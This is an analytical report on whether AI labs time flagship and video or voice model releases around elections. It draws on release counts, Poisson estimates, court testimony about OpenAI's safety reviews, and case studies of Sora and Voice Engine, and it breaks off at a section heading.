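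Political favours could bring a launch forward or delay it. An incumbent would probably like a lab to announce a new data centre or show off national technology just before the vote, but would not want it to release a tool that floods the campaign with fake videos. The Chinese study suggests that companies delay whatever might embarrass their political patrons, which in AI could be a report of a security incident rather than a model. This finding is more likely to apply to Chinese labs than to American ones, because the Chinese state has far more control over companies than the American government does.

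Most of the studies that measure a fall put it between 4% and 18%, and none found that companies stopped investing or listing altogether until after the vote. If elections affect AI launches to a similar degree, the effect will be very hard to detect in so few releases.

### Research that uses AI release dates

No published study seems to test whether labs time their releases around elections. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) examines how models behaved, not when labs released them. It covers 12 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions, asked almost daily from July to November 2024, and examines how the answers changed across model updates and with the user's identity.

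Financial researchers have compiled lists of release dates to study how markets react to new models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) used 47 releases between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. Long-term US government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. The effect was roughly zero across all 47 releases, so the result depends on which models are included.

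Björkegren points out that treating these movements in bond yields as effects of AI requires release dates to be random with respect to anything else that moves yields. Elections can also move yields, so if labs launched closed models at politically convenient times, some of the apparent reaction to AI could be a reaction to politics. The research assumes that release dates are unrelated to election timing but doesn't test this.

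*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses 29 releases by five leading developers and 36 by others. Some of its dates come from sources other than launch announcements. It uses the date of a research paper for one open-weight model from December 2024, and a page from Amazon's cloud service for DeepSeek-R1. An error of a day or two matters little over a long period, but it can put a launch on the wrong side of an election.

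### Counting flagship launches

Counting launches requires a rule about which models to include. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a large public dataset that defines a "frontier" model as one that was among the top ten for training compute when it came out. This definition is useful for studying trends in computing, but it can miss upgrades that customers regard as major launches. Developers also often disclose too little for anyone to calculate the compute precisely. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that mentions only "months" of training.

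The count below uses a different rule. It includes each launch in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI (the company behind the chatbot Grok) first gave at least some of the public a new or upgraded version of its main general-purpose model. It dates each launch by its announcement. It excludes smaller companion models, coding models, image, video, voice and search products, and test versions without a version number.

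For comparison, the table also covers the same weeks of 2025, when the United States had neither a presidential election nor midterms. The 2025 dates come from Evertune's *AI Model Release Tracker*, except for xAI, which the tracker doesn't cover. The 2025 xAI date and all the 2024 dates come from the labs' own announcements.

| Lab | 60 days before 5 Nov 2024 | 60 days after | 60 days before 4 Nov 2025 | 60 days after |
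|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview, 12 Sept | o1, 5 Dec | None | GPT-5.1, 12 Nov; GPT-5.2, 11 Dec |
| Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 Oct | None | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sept | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov |
| Google | Upgraded Gemini 1.5 Pro, 24 Sept | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 Dec | None | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov |
| Meta | Llama 3.2, 25 Sept | Llama 3.3, 6 Dec | None | None |
| xAI | None | Upgraded Grok-2, mid-Dec | None | Grok 4.1, 17 Nov |
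| Total | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

In 2024 the labs launched four flagship models before the election and four after it. Anthropic launched its upgraded model exactly two weeks before election day, along with a feature that let it operate a computer. The first flagship after the election came a month later, so there was no immediate rush of launches. This is fairly good evidence against a general freeze on flagship launches before the election.

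There was no federal election in 2025, yet the 2025 columns look much more like an election effect. One launch came before the date and five came after it, a pattern that could be mistaken for labs holding back their models until after a vote.

Some of the choices behind the table are debatable. Google sells Flash as its lighter, cheaper line, but the table includes Gemini 2.0 Flash because it was the first model of a new generation. Counting only new generations would leave o1-preview before the 2024 vote and Gemini 2.0 Flash after it. That would still be a tie, but with only two launches it would mean almost nothing.

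More seriously, the count leaves out the products a lab would have most reason to hold back during a campaign. For example, the table excludes OpenAI's video generator Sora, released on 9 December 2024, because it isn't a general-purpose text model. Labs could have launched their chatbots on schedule and still held back video and voice tools because of the election.

For 2026, the window before the vote ran from 4 September to 2 November. It can't yet be compared with the window after the vote, which doesn't close until 2 January 2027, and Evertune last updated its tracker on 17 August, before either window opened. GPT-6 Astra doesn't count as a pre-vote release because OpenAI announced it on 3 September, one day too early. It would count if the rule used the date Business and Pro customers got it, 4 September.

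### What chance alone can do

Evertune's list gives a rough idea of the normal pace. By the same rule, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta launched 15 to 18 flagships in the year to 17 August 2026, depending on how a few borderline cases are counted, or about two and a half to three every 60 days. The list has errors (it dates Meta's Llama 4 to April 2026, a year late), but three every 60 days is a reasonable round figure.

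On that basis, about six launches would normally fall in the two pre-election windows of 2024 and 2026 combined. The actual number will vary by chance. If launches happen independently and at a steady average rate, the probability of seeing exactly k of them when λ are expected is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

which is known as the Poisson distribution. The table uses it to compare three cases. In one, elections have no effect and six launches are expected. In another, elections reduce launches by 18%, the larger of the two estimates for stock market listings. In the last, they cut launches by half.

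| Launches in the two windows | No effect (6 expected) | 18% fewer (4.9 expected) | Half as many (3 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.7% | 5% |
| One or none | 1.7% | 4% | 20% |
| Two or fewer | 6% | 13% | 42% |
| Three or fewer | 15% | 28% | 65% |

Researchers usually treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. By that standard, if six launches were expected, only one launch or none would count as evidence of an election effect. Three or fewer would happen about 15% of the time without any political influence. Even if elections halved the number of launches, the test would detect the effect only one time in five.

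The 2024 result has already ruled out a significant finding for the two election windows combined. The labs launched four flagships before that vote, so the combined total can't be lower than four, and chance alone would produce four or fewer 29% of the time. The 2026 window could be tested by itself, but with three launches expected, there is a 5% chance of seeing none even if the election has no effect.

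To have about an 80% chance of detecting a halving in launches, researchers would need election windows with about 20 expected launches in total. At three per window, that would take seven federal elections, or about 14 years. Detecting an 18% reduction would require around 170 expected launches, which would take more than a century at the same rate. Including elections in other countries would speed this up, but labs often launch in many countries at once, so it isn't clear whose election they would be avoiding. Simultaneous launches also rule out the comparison between neighbouring states that made the evidence on stock market listings persuasive.

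These calculations understate the probability that a window is empty by chance, because they treat launches as independent when launches tend to cluster. Evertune lists eight new models between 12 November and 18 December 2025, then none for seven weeks, until 5 February 2026.

### Conferences, rivals and holidays

Some of the clustering occurs because technology companies often launch products at their own conferences, whose dates they choose months ahead. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash, a video model and a redesigned search box on 19 May 2026, during its annual I/O conference. Meta presented Llama 3.2 at its Connect event in September 2024, and OpenAI held developer conferences in October 2024 and October 2025. Autumn conferences can move launches into the weeks before an election, which might hide a tendency to hold models back.

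Labs also respond to each other. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex the same day. Two launches like these are probably closer to one event than to two independent decisions. If one lab postpones a model because of an election, rivalry could also lead a lab with no political worries to change its release date.

The end-of-year holidays cause a bias that adding more elections to the sample can't remove. Labs have a reason to launch before customers and staff leave in late December. US general elections always take place in early November, so the 60 days after one always include the weeks before the holidays. Researchers would have to compare election years with odd-numbered years, as in the table, but there have been few of those too.

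Chinese labs also have the Lunar New Year to consider. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that surprised American competitors, on 20 January 2025, nine days before the holiday. Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max on New Year's Day in the lunar calendar. The holiday falls more than 60 days after a November election, but a 90-day window can include it, along with any launches that American labs bring forward in response to Chinese releases. R1 also came out on the day of President Trump's second inauguration. The holiday and politics are both plausible explanations for its date, and a single launch isn't enough to separate them.

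## Insider accounts: reputation and rivalry in release decisions

Court testimony, the labs' own safety documents and leaks from staff meetings sometimes show what executives were worried about, which release dates can't. Most of the accounts below concern 2022 to 2024, when the labs were smaller and politicians paid them less attention, so they are better evidence of how a lab weighs a release than of what any lab would do now.

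### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google presented LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021. For the next year and a half it let the public try LaMDA only in a few restricted demonstrations. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's employees wanted to know why a rival had released a chatbot to the public before Google did.

At a company-wide meeting in December 2022, a Google employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. Dean accepted that people seemed to want this kind of tool, according to 9to5Google (2022). Gizmodo reported that Dean and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, feared a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's brand. All three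 outlets relied on CNBC's report of the meeting, so they count as one source.

About two months later, on 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. It opened Bard to its first public users on 21 March.

Few release decisions come this close to a controlled comparison. Google's leaders and underlying technology were the same in December and February, but by February ChatGPT had become hugely popular. Under the earlier formula, each week of waiting now hurt Google more.

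Google went ahead with Bard even though its leaders had predicted the kind of embarrassment that followed. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Mollman (2023) described the February demonstration as "demoralizing" for Google and reported that employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans at another meeting in early March.

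Rivalry with ChatGPT very probably hastened the launch of Bard (renamed Gemini in 2024), but nobody outside Google can say by how many months. Dean had told the December meeting that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", so it might have launched something in 2023 anyway. ChatGPT may also have made errors less damaging, since users had already spent two months with a chatbot that made things up.

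### Claude and the cost of holding back

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. The company wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude became available to outside customers on 14 March 2023.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner examined this decision in *Decoding Intentions*, which CSET published in October 2023. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They were more critical of OpenAI. They considered its safety document for GPT-4 thorough, but argued that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

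Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting to release Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But the strength of a costly signal depends on how much a company expects to lose when it decides. In mid-2022 nobody knew how valuable a chatbot would be, and even OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview. Anthropic probably expected to give up much less than it did, so the eventual loss exaggerates the strength of the signal.

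Anthropic was also little more than a year old, and might have struggled to serve millions of users even if it had wanted to.

It is also unclear whether holding Claude back slowed other labs down. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to release ChatGPT quickly. If that is right, Claude helped to start a race even though Anthropic had kept it private partly to avoid one. Anthropic also did not always hold its models back. In March 2024 it launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors on most common tests.

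### The quarrel on OpenAI's board

Toner was a director of OpenAI when CSET published her comparison of the two companies. In testimony for a 2026 trial, she said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked to speak to her about it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI then, and she said that what she had written worried him (Local News Matters, 2026). In a 2024 interview, she had also said that Altman then tried to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment (*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024).

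The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned the following Tuesday, and Toner left. The paper was only one of their disputes. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Toner testified the board had acted on a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause".

The episode is rare evidence of how government pressure affected a lab internally in those years. According to Toner, the investigation made Altman sensitive to what a director published. It doesn't seem to have slowed OpenAI's model releases. The company launched GPT-4 Turbo that same November and, Toner said, skipped a safety review to do so.

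### The forecasters who favoured a later GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch, partly because it was worried about "acceleration risk", the possibility that releasing such a capable model would lead other developers to lower their safety standards and move faster.

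To study the risk that releasing GPT-4 would accelerate a race between AI labs, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in prediction competitions. It asked them how changing the model's release date, publicity and sales approach would affect measurable signs of a race. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would launching it more quietly than GPT-3.

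OpenAI didn't wait another six months, which would have moved the launch to mid-September 2023. By the time it announced GPT-4, Microsoft had already been using the model in its Bing chatbot for five weeks. The launch wasn't especially quiet, as OpenAI's president demonstrated GPT-4 on a public livestream the same day. OpenAI did warn that low-key publicity has a limited effect when a product offers something new that anyone can use, and ChatGPT had just shown this.

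OpenAI had little reason to invent a forecast that made its decision look worse, so the document is good evidence that the company considered how rivals would react, got a prediction in favour of waiting, and launched anyway. The forecast doesn't prove that OpenAI chose the wrong date, because the forecasters were asked about only one risk, while OpenAI also wanted people to benefit from the model and wanted to learn from how they used it. The company called the method experimental and didn't say how large the predicted effects were, how many forecasters took part, or whether its executives had the results before they settled on March.

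| Lab | Model | Existed by | Stated reason for holding it back | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA | May 2021 | Reputational risk | 21 March 2023, as Bard |
| Anthropic | Claude | Spring 2022 | Safety research | 14 March 2023 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | August 2022 | Safety work and fear of racing | 14 March 2023 |

The labs had held these models back for seven to 22 months, then launched all three within a week. ChatGPT's success is a much simpler explanation than three separate sets of concerns happening to clear up at once, at least for Google and Anthropic. The explanation is least certain for GPT-4, because OpenAI had been preparing its launch since August and might have been ready in March regardless.

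### Testing to a deadline

Rivalry can also shorten a lab's tests without visibly changing its launch date. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance and that the team checking for catastrophic risks had to squeeze its tests into about a week. Employees complained that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

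OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published about three months after the launch, gives a calmer account, in which outside experts began looking for new risks in early versions of the model while it was still in development. Both accounts could be true, because the employees were complaining about the last round of internal tests, and months of work on early versions can't fully replace tests of the finished model.

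A few months later, some staff similarly complained that OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 prematurely, according to *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). OpenAI had launched the o1 preview less than eight weeks before the 2024 presidential election. If the staff were right, the company was rushing out a flagship model when fear of the election should have slowed it down.

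In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well explain part of the change, though it helps much less when an expert has to spend days probing a model by hand. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

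However, METR got about four times as long to test GPT-5 in August 2025 as it got for GPT-4.5 that February.

If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI cut its tests short to meet a release date, so safety work had little power to delay GPT-4o, and something else, most likely competition with Google, determined when it came out.

### Release decisions in the Musk trial

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and several former directors and executives testified. Release decisions came up mainly because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman had misled the board. The judge did not want to go further into the subject and told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI", according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman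 — Day 4*.

Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). In partial defence of OpenAI, as Toner's own paper had acknowledged, ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, a model that many of OpenAI's customers already had, so the company may not have thought of it as a major release. But directors can't ask to delay a launch they don't know about, whether they are worried about safety, politics or anything else.

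The most specific testimony concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a committee that OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release. Toner said that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the committee's approval, and that OpenAI had then released GPT-4 Turbo without a committee review, after Altman told the directors that it didn't need one. The Microsoft incident shows that a lab doesn't always control its release dates, since a partner with access to the model can release it first.

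Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, gave similar evidence. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the committee. When asked whether she believed that was true, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She said she had sent the model through the committee anyway (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). If she was talking about GPT-4 Turbo, her account is hard to reconcile with Toner's, unless the committee reviewed the model only after its release.

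Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a team preparing for the risks of highly capable AI, testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This fits the view that competition was driving releases, but in the reported testimony Campbell didn't link the change to any particular model's release date.

Musk's lawyer also asked David Schizer, an expert on charities, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Schizer replied that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer was an opinion about how boards should behave, so it isn't evidence that the incident happened. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated he had earned at least $300,000 from the case so far.

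Altman told the court that he disagreed with witnesses who had called him dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled the people he worked with, Altman first avoided a direct answer, then called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to The Mendocino Voice.

The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The lawsuit was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Toner and Murati were right about the safety reviews.

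None of this testimony suggests that OpenAI changed a release date because of an election or public anger. That is only weak evidence that it never did, because the lawyers were arguing about a charity's obligations and had little reason to ask.

### Who benefits from each account

Nearly everyone who has talked about these decisions had something to gain or lose.

| Witness | Reason for caution | Reason to believe them |
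|---|---|---|
| Toner | Lost her board seat in the fight over Altman | Had already told the story about ChatGPT's launch in 2024 |
| Murati | Runs a competing AI company | Wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 |
| Zilis | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with Musk | Considered Altman a friend, and agrees with Toner about ChatGPT |
| Campbell | Left after OpenAI dissolved her team | Worked on safety there while the company was changing |
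| Altman | Musk wanted the court to remove him | Took part in the decisions himself |

Murati's evidence on the safety committee is probably the strongest. She was directly involved and under oath, and she had pressed the board to justify firing Altman, so she wasn't simply looking for reasons to condemn him. Peters reported that she called her criticism "completely management related", which makes it less likely that she was exaggerating the safety problem. Toner and Zilis had different loyalties but gave similar accounts of ChatGPT's launch, which makes their accounts more convincing together than separately.

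The anonymous employees who complained about GPT-4o and o1 are harder to assess, since readers can't know what they wanted. People who think a launch went smoothly rarely call a journalist, so leaks tend to make labs look more reckless than they are. System cards have the opposite bias, because companies write them partly to reassure customers and regulators.

Accounts of restraint warrant as much scepticism as accounts of haste. Amodei's account of Claude supports Anthropic's reputation as the careful lab and gives a flattering explanation for why it fell behind with consumers. Google's leaders were speaking to employees who thought the company had missed a huge opportunity, and citing "reputational risk" was more comfortable than admitting that they had misjudged the market.

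## Case reports: video and voice systems held back in the 2024 election year

The insiders in the Musk trial said almost nothing about elections, but in March 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told The Wall Street Journal that the risk of election misinformation would affect the release of Sora, the company's video generator. Two weeks later OpenAI mentioned the election year again when it previewed Voice Engine, which copies a person's voice from a 15-second recording. No other lab seems to have linked unreleased products to elections so openly.

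### Sora, from preview to launch

OpenAI first showed Sora on 15 February 2024. It could turn a written description into a minute of realistic video, but only testers and selected artists could use it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is stuck in research limbo*, Bloomberg reported later that month that OpenAI wanted to avoid safety risks, especially with a US election coming, and that the model had technical problems.

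When the Journal asked Murati whether she would be comfortable releasing Sora before November, she called misinformation "certainly a consideration". She said OpenAI would not release "anything that we don't feel confident on" regarding its effect on "global elections" (Hetzner, 2024, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*).

This was a condition for release and didn't set a date. In the same interview, Murati said Sora would come out "definitely this year" and perhaps in "a few months" (Shivam, 2024, *Sora*). A few months from March meant summer, so OpenAI apparently hadn't yet decided to wait for the US vote. If "global elections" meant all of them, there was hardly a good month to launch, because India voted from April to June, the European Union in June and the United Kingdom in July.

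Murati also said that Sora was "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and that the company wanted to bring the cost down to a similar level. OpenAI had focused on making the model as capable as possible and was only starting to make it affordable.

Some months later OpenAI gave CNBC another reason, saying Sora was still in research "due to conversations with policymakers", as quoted by The Decoder. Officials may have asked the company to wait, or OpenAI may just have been showing them what was coming. No public record of a request seems to exist.

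Testing of Sora took most of 2024. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), outside testers tried a version without product safeguards early in the year. Testers in nine countries then tested the product itself from September into December and examined more than 15,000 generations. They found, for example, that medical or science-fiction settings weakened the block on erotic videos until OpenAI added further protections.

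On 31 October, five days before the US election, OpenAI executives answered questions on Reddit. Kevin Weil, the product chief, said the company still had to perfect Sora, deal with safety and impersonation, and find enough computing capacity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*. Weil didn't mention the election, although "impersonation" could include impersonation of candidates.

OpenAI launched Sora on 9 December, 34 days after the US election, as part of 12 days of product announcements. The launch version was much faster than the February version, but demand was so high that OpenAI suspended new sign-ups the same day. Customers in the UK and the EU had to wait until the end of February 2025, although their own elections had ended long before.

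### Voice Engine's missing launch

The public had been hearing Voice Engine for months before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) dates the model to late 2022. The model produced ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023, and developers could use it with six preset voices from November. OpenAI held back only the ability to copy anyone's voice.

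OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published on 29 March, discussed that ability and described the risks as "especially top of mind in an election year". A small group of partners had been testing the system since late 2023. They had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated.

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire had already received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Before a wide release, OpenAI wanted a way to check that speakers had agreed to the use of their voices, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to imitate. Neither condition was tied to the election date. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using voices as passwords.

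OpenAI had still not launched the system when the 2024 election took place. In May 2025 only a short list of partners had access, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn't be allowed to use anyway* (2025). The article suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to avoid controversy in an election year, but that can't explain why the delay continued for six months after the election.

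OpenAI's 2026 developer documentation shows that it still considers copying a voice risky. *Text to speech* limits voice copying to "eligible customers", who must also supply a recording of the speaker's consent. According to OpenAI, any customer of its developer platform can create a voice from a written description. A company worried about impersonation, including fraud, would set these same limits whether or not an election was near.

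### Does the election explanation fit?

Sora fits some of the earlier predictions for a delay caused by the election calendar, while Voice Engine fits only one.

| Prediction | Sora | Voice Engine |
|---|---|---|
| The lab holds back tools that could disrupt a campaign | Yes | Yes |
| The wait ends just after the vote | Roughly: 34 days later | No: still restricted six months later |
| Rivals hold back similar tools | Start-ups didn't; Google and Meta did | ElevenLabs didn't |
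| The product launches with few changes | No: faster model, new safeguards | No wide launch |

The timing of Sora's launch is the best evidence that the elections delayed it, and CyberScoop later stated as fact that OpenAI had held it until after the elections because of disinformation. But if outside testers were still working on the product in December, Sora may not have been ready in October, whatever the executives thought about the vote. However, if OpenAI had privately given up on launching before November, it would have had no reason to start those tests earlier.

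Rivals released similar systems in the meantime. Runway, an American start-up, opened its Gen-3 Alpha video model to the public in July, and the Chinese company Kuaishou made its Kling model available worldwide the same month. MiniMax and Vidu also launched video generators. In August xAI gave paying users of its chatbot Grok an image generator with few restrictions on pictures of politicians, and fake images of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris soon spread. In voice cloning, ElevenLabs already had more than 40% of the Fortune 500 as users in March, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

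The larger companies were more careful. Google presented its video model Veo in May and Meta presented Movie Gen in October, but neither opened its model to the general public before the vote. That looks like election caution until one considers the cost. A Meta executive said that Movie Gen was still too expensive and too slow to release. (Google had also paused Gemini's images of people in February, but because of a backlash over historical inaccuracy.)

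Once Kling and Runway were available, keeping Sora private did less to protect voters, since anyone who wanted a fake video could make one elsewhere. It still protected OpenAI, which would have been named in hearings about AI if someone had made a notorious fake with Sora. From July onwards, reputational risk is therefore a better explanation for holding Sora back than concern for the elections themselves.

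OpenAI's other releases show that its caution was narrow. The company kept releasing text models, as the count of launches around election day showed. In September it gave paying customers a much more lifelike voice mode, limited to preset voices. In the last week before the vote, it added web search to ChatGPT, as PYMNTS reported, which let users ask the chatbot about campaign news.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that making users' videos cost $15 million a day, and Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* quoted a spokesperson who mentioned growing demand for computing. These later events make Sora's cost look like a serious obstacle, but the estimate is weak evidence of the cost in 2024 because the app had gained many more users than a 2024 launch would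 have had.

The company's caution about elections may also have faded. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, five weeks before Virginia and New Jersey elected governors. The *Sora 2 System Card* says OpenAI initially limited invitations and banned uploading videos or realistic photographs of people. State elections are smaller than a presidential one, but a company determined to keep new video tools out of campaigns could have waited until mid-November.

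Elections probably influenced Sora's safeguards, and they may have stopped OpenAI from launching a rough version in the summer, but cost and unfinished testing alone could explain most of the wait for Sora. The election explains very little about why Voice Engine was held back.

### The GPT-5 rumour

Some ChatGPT users suspected that OpenAI was also delaying GPT-5 until after the election. No one at the company seems to have said so publicly, and the dates make it unlikely.

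In mid-2024 a commenter on *Zachary's Shortform* discussed news that pointed to a launch in late 2025. The commenter thought the model then in training had probably turned out too weak to be called GPT-5. In October The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to release a model code-named Orion by December, which would have fit the theory of an election delay. Sam Altman called the report "random fantasy", and OpenAI confirmed that Orion would not come out that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024). Altman was denying only the December launch, and nobody seems to have asked him whether the election had delayed the model.

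In the Reddit session on 31 October, Altman repeated that there would be no GPT-5 in 2024 (AIwire, *Sam Altman Says No GPT-5 This Year in Reddit AMA*, 2024). He wrote that the company was prioritizing its reasoning model o1 and could not "ship as many things in parallel as we'd like to" (Tom's Hardware, *ChatGPT-5 won't be coming this year*). Two weeks later, BGR relayed a Bloomberg report that Orion was still not good enough to release.

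In February 2025, Altman laid out a plan to release GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5 (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5*). GPT-4.5, previously known as Orion, came out later that month. GPT-5 launched on 7 August, nine months after the election (Fortune, 2025). If the election had been the obstacle, OpenAI would have had little reason to wait so long afterward.

### Launching and blocking

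A lab that worries about elections can refuse requests for election fakes instead of delaying its launch. Most of the industry chose this in 2024.

On 16 February 2024, the day after OpenAI showed Sora, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference. The signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, ElevenLabs and X, promised to take reasonable precautions against AI content that deceives voters, such as labelling its origin, looking for it on their platforms and responding when they found it. The accord did not commit them to postponing any product. Runway, Kuaishou and Midjourney did not sign.

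The accord covered realistic fake audio, video and images, but not ordinary text. OpenAI similarly held back video and voice cloning while releasing its text models as usual. This suggests that the company and its industry both pictured election risk as a convincing fake of a candidate.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the main US candidates in the month before the election. Google stopped Gemini from answering many election questions. Grok did worse, giving users wrong ballot deadlines for several states after Biden left the race in July. Five state election chiefs complained to Elon Musk. It took weeks for the chatbot to start referring people with election questions to a government website, which would be too slow for a false video that can do its damage in a day.

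In OpenAI's test of about 500 synthetic prompts, Sora's filter caught 98.23% of deceptive election content, and 88.80% of what it flagged was deceptive. At that rate, about 11 in every 100 blocked requests would be innocent. If each deceptive request had an independent 1.77% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 versions would have a 59% chance of getting at least one video. OpenAI might ban that person first, but a determined user would also learn from each refusal.

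In Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's Sora Is Here*, the human rights group WITNESS pointed to another weakness. Shaky handheld footage looks authentic to viewers, so a video can mislead through its style even if it shows nothing forbidden. Such videos are hard to filter because the deception depends on what someone later claims about them. NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* reported that Sora 2 still produced false or misleading news videos in 80% of tests, including one of a Moldovan election official destroying ballots.

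Releasing a system with filters also saves less time than it appears to, because someone has to build and test the filters. For Sora, this work was still going on when Americans voted.

### What AI did to the 2024 elections

The widespread use of AI-made election fakes that people feared in 2024 mostly did not happen. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the US result, but warned that researchers had too little data to rule out an effect. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, also found that only about 6% of the roughly 1,000 pieces of US election misinformation it had collected involved generative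 AI.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world. In half of them, nobody meant to deceive, as when a campaign used AI to translate a speech. They judged that in most of the others, people could have made equally misleading content without AI at little cost. They concluded that demand for false stories matters more than the supply of tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, takes the same view in *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*.

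These findings don't prove that holding back Sora was pointless, since nobody can count the fakes people would have made with it. But Kling and Runway were available for months before the US vote and had no obvious effect on it. The findings may not hold for later elections. Mowshowitz quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thinks the world "probably declared victory too early", and the two agree that image and video tools have improved greatly since 2024.

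The labs may also have focused on the wrong products by holding back video and voice systems rather than text chatbots. In an experiment conducted before the US election and published in *Nature* in December 2025, about 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI model that argued for one of the candidates. The model that favoured Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. The effect would be smaller in a real campaign, where voters can close the chat instead of having to read the arguments. Still, the model used only ordinary text, and labs released chatbots of this kind throughout the year.

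### OpenAI stops testing for persuasion

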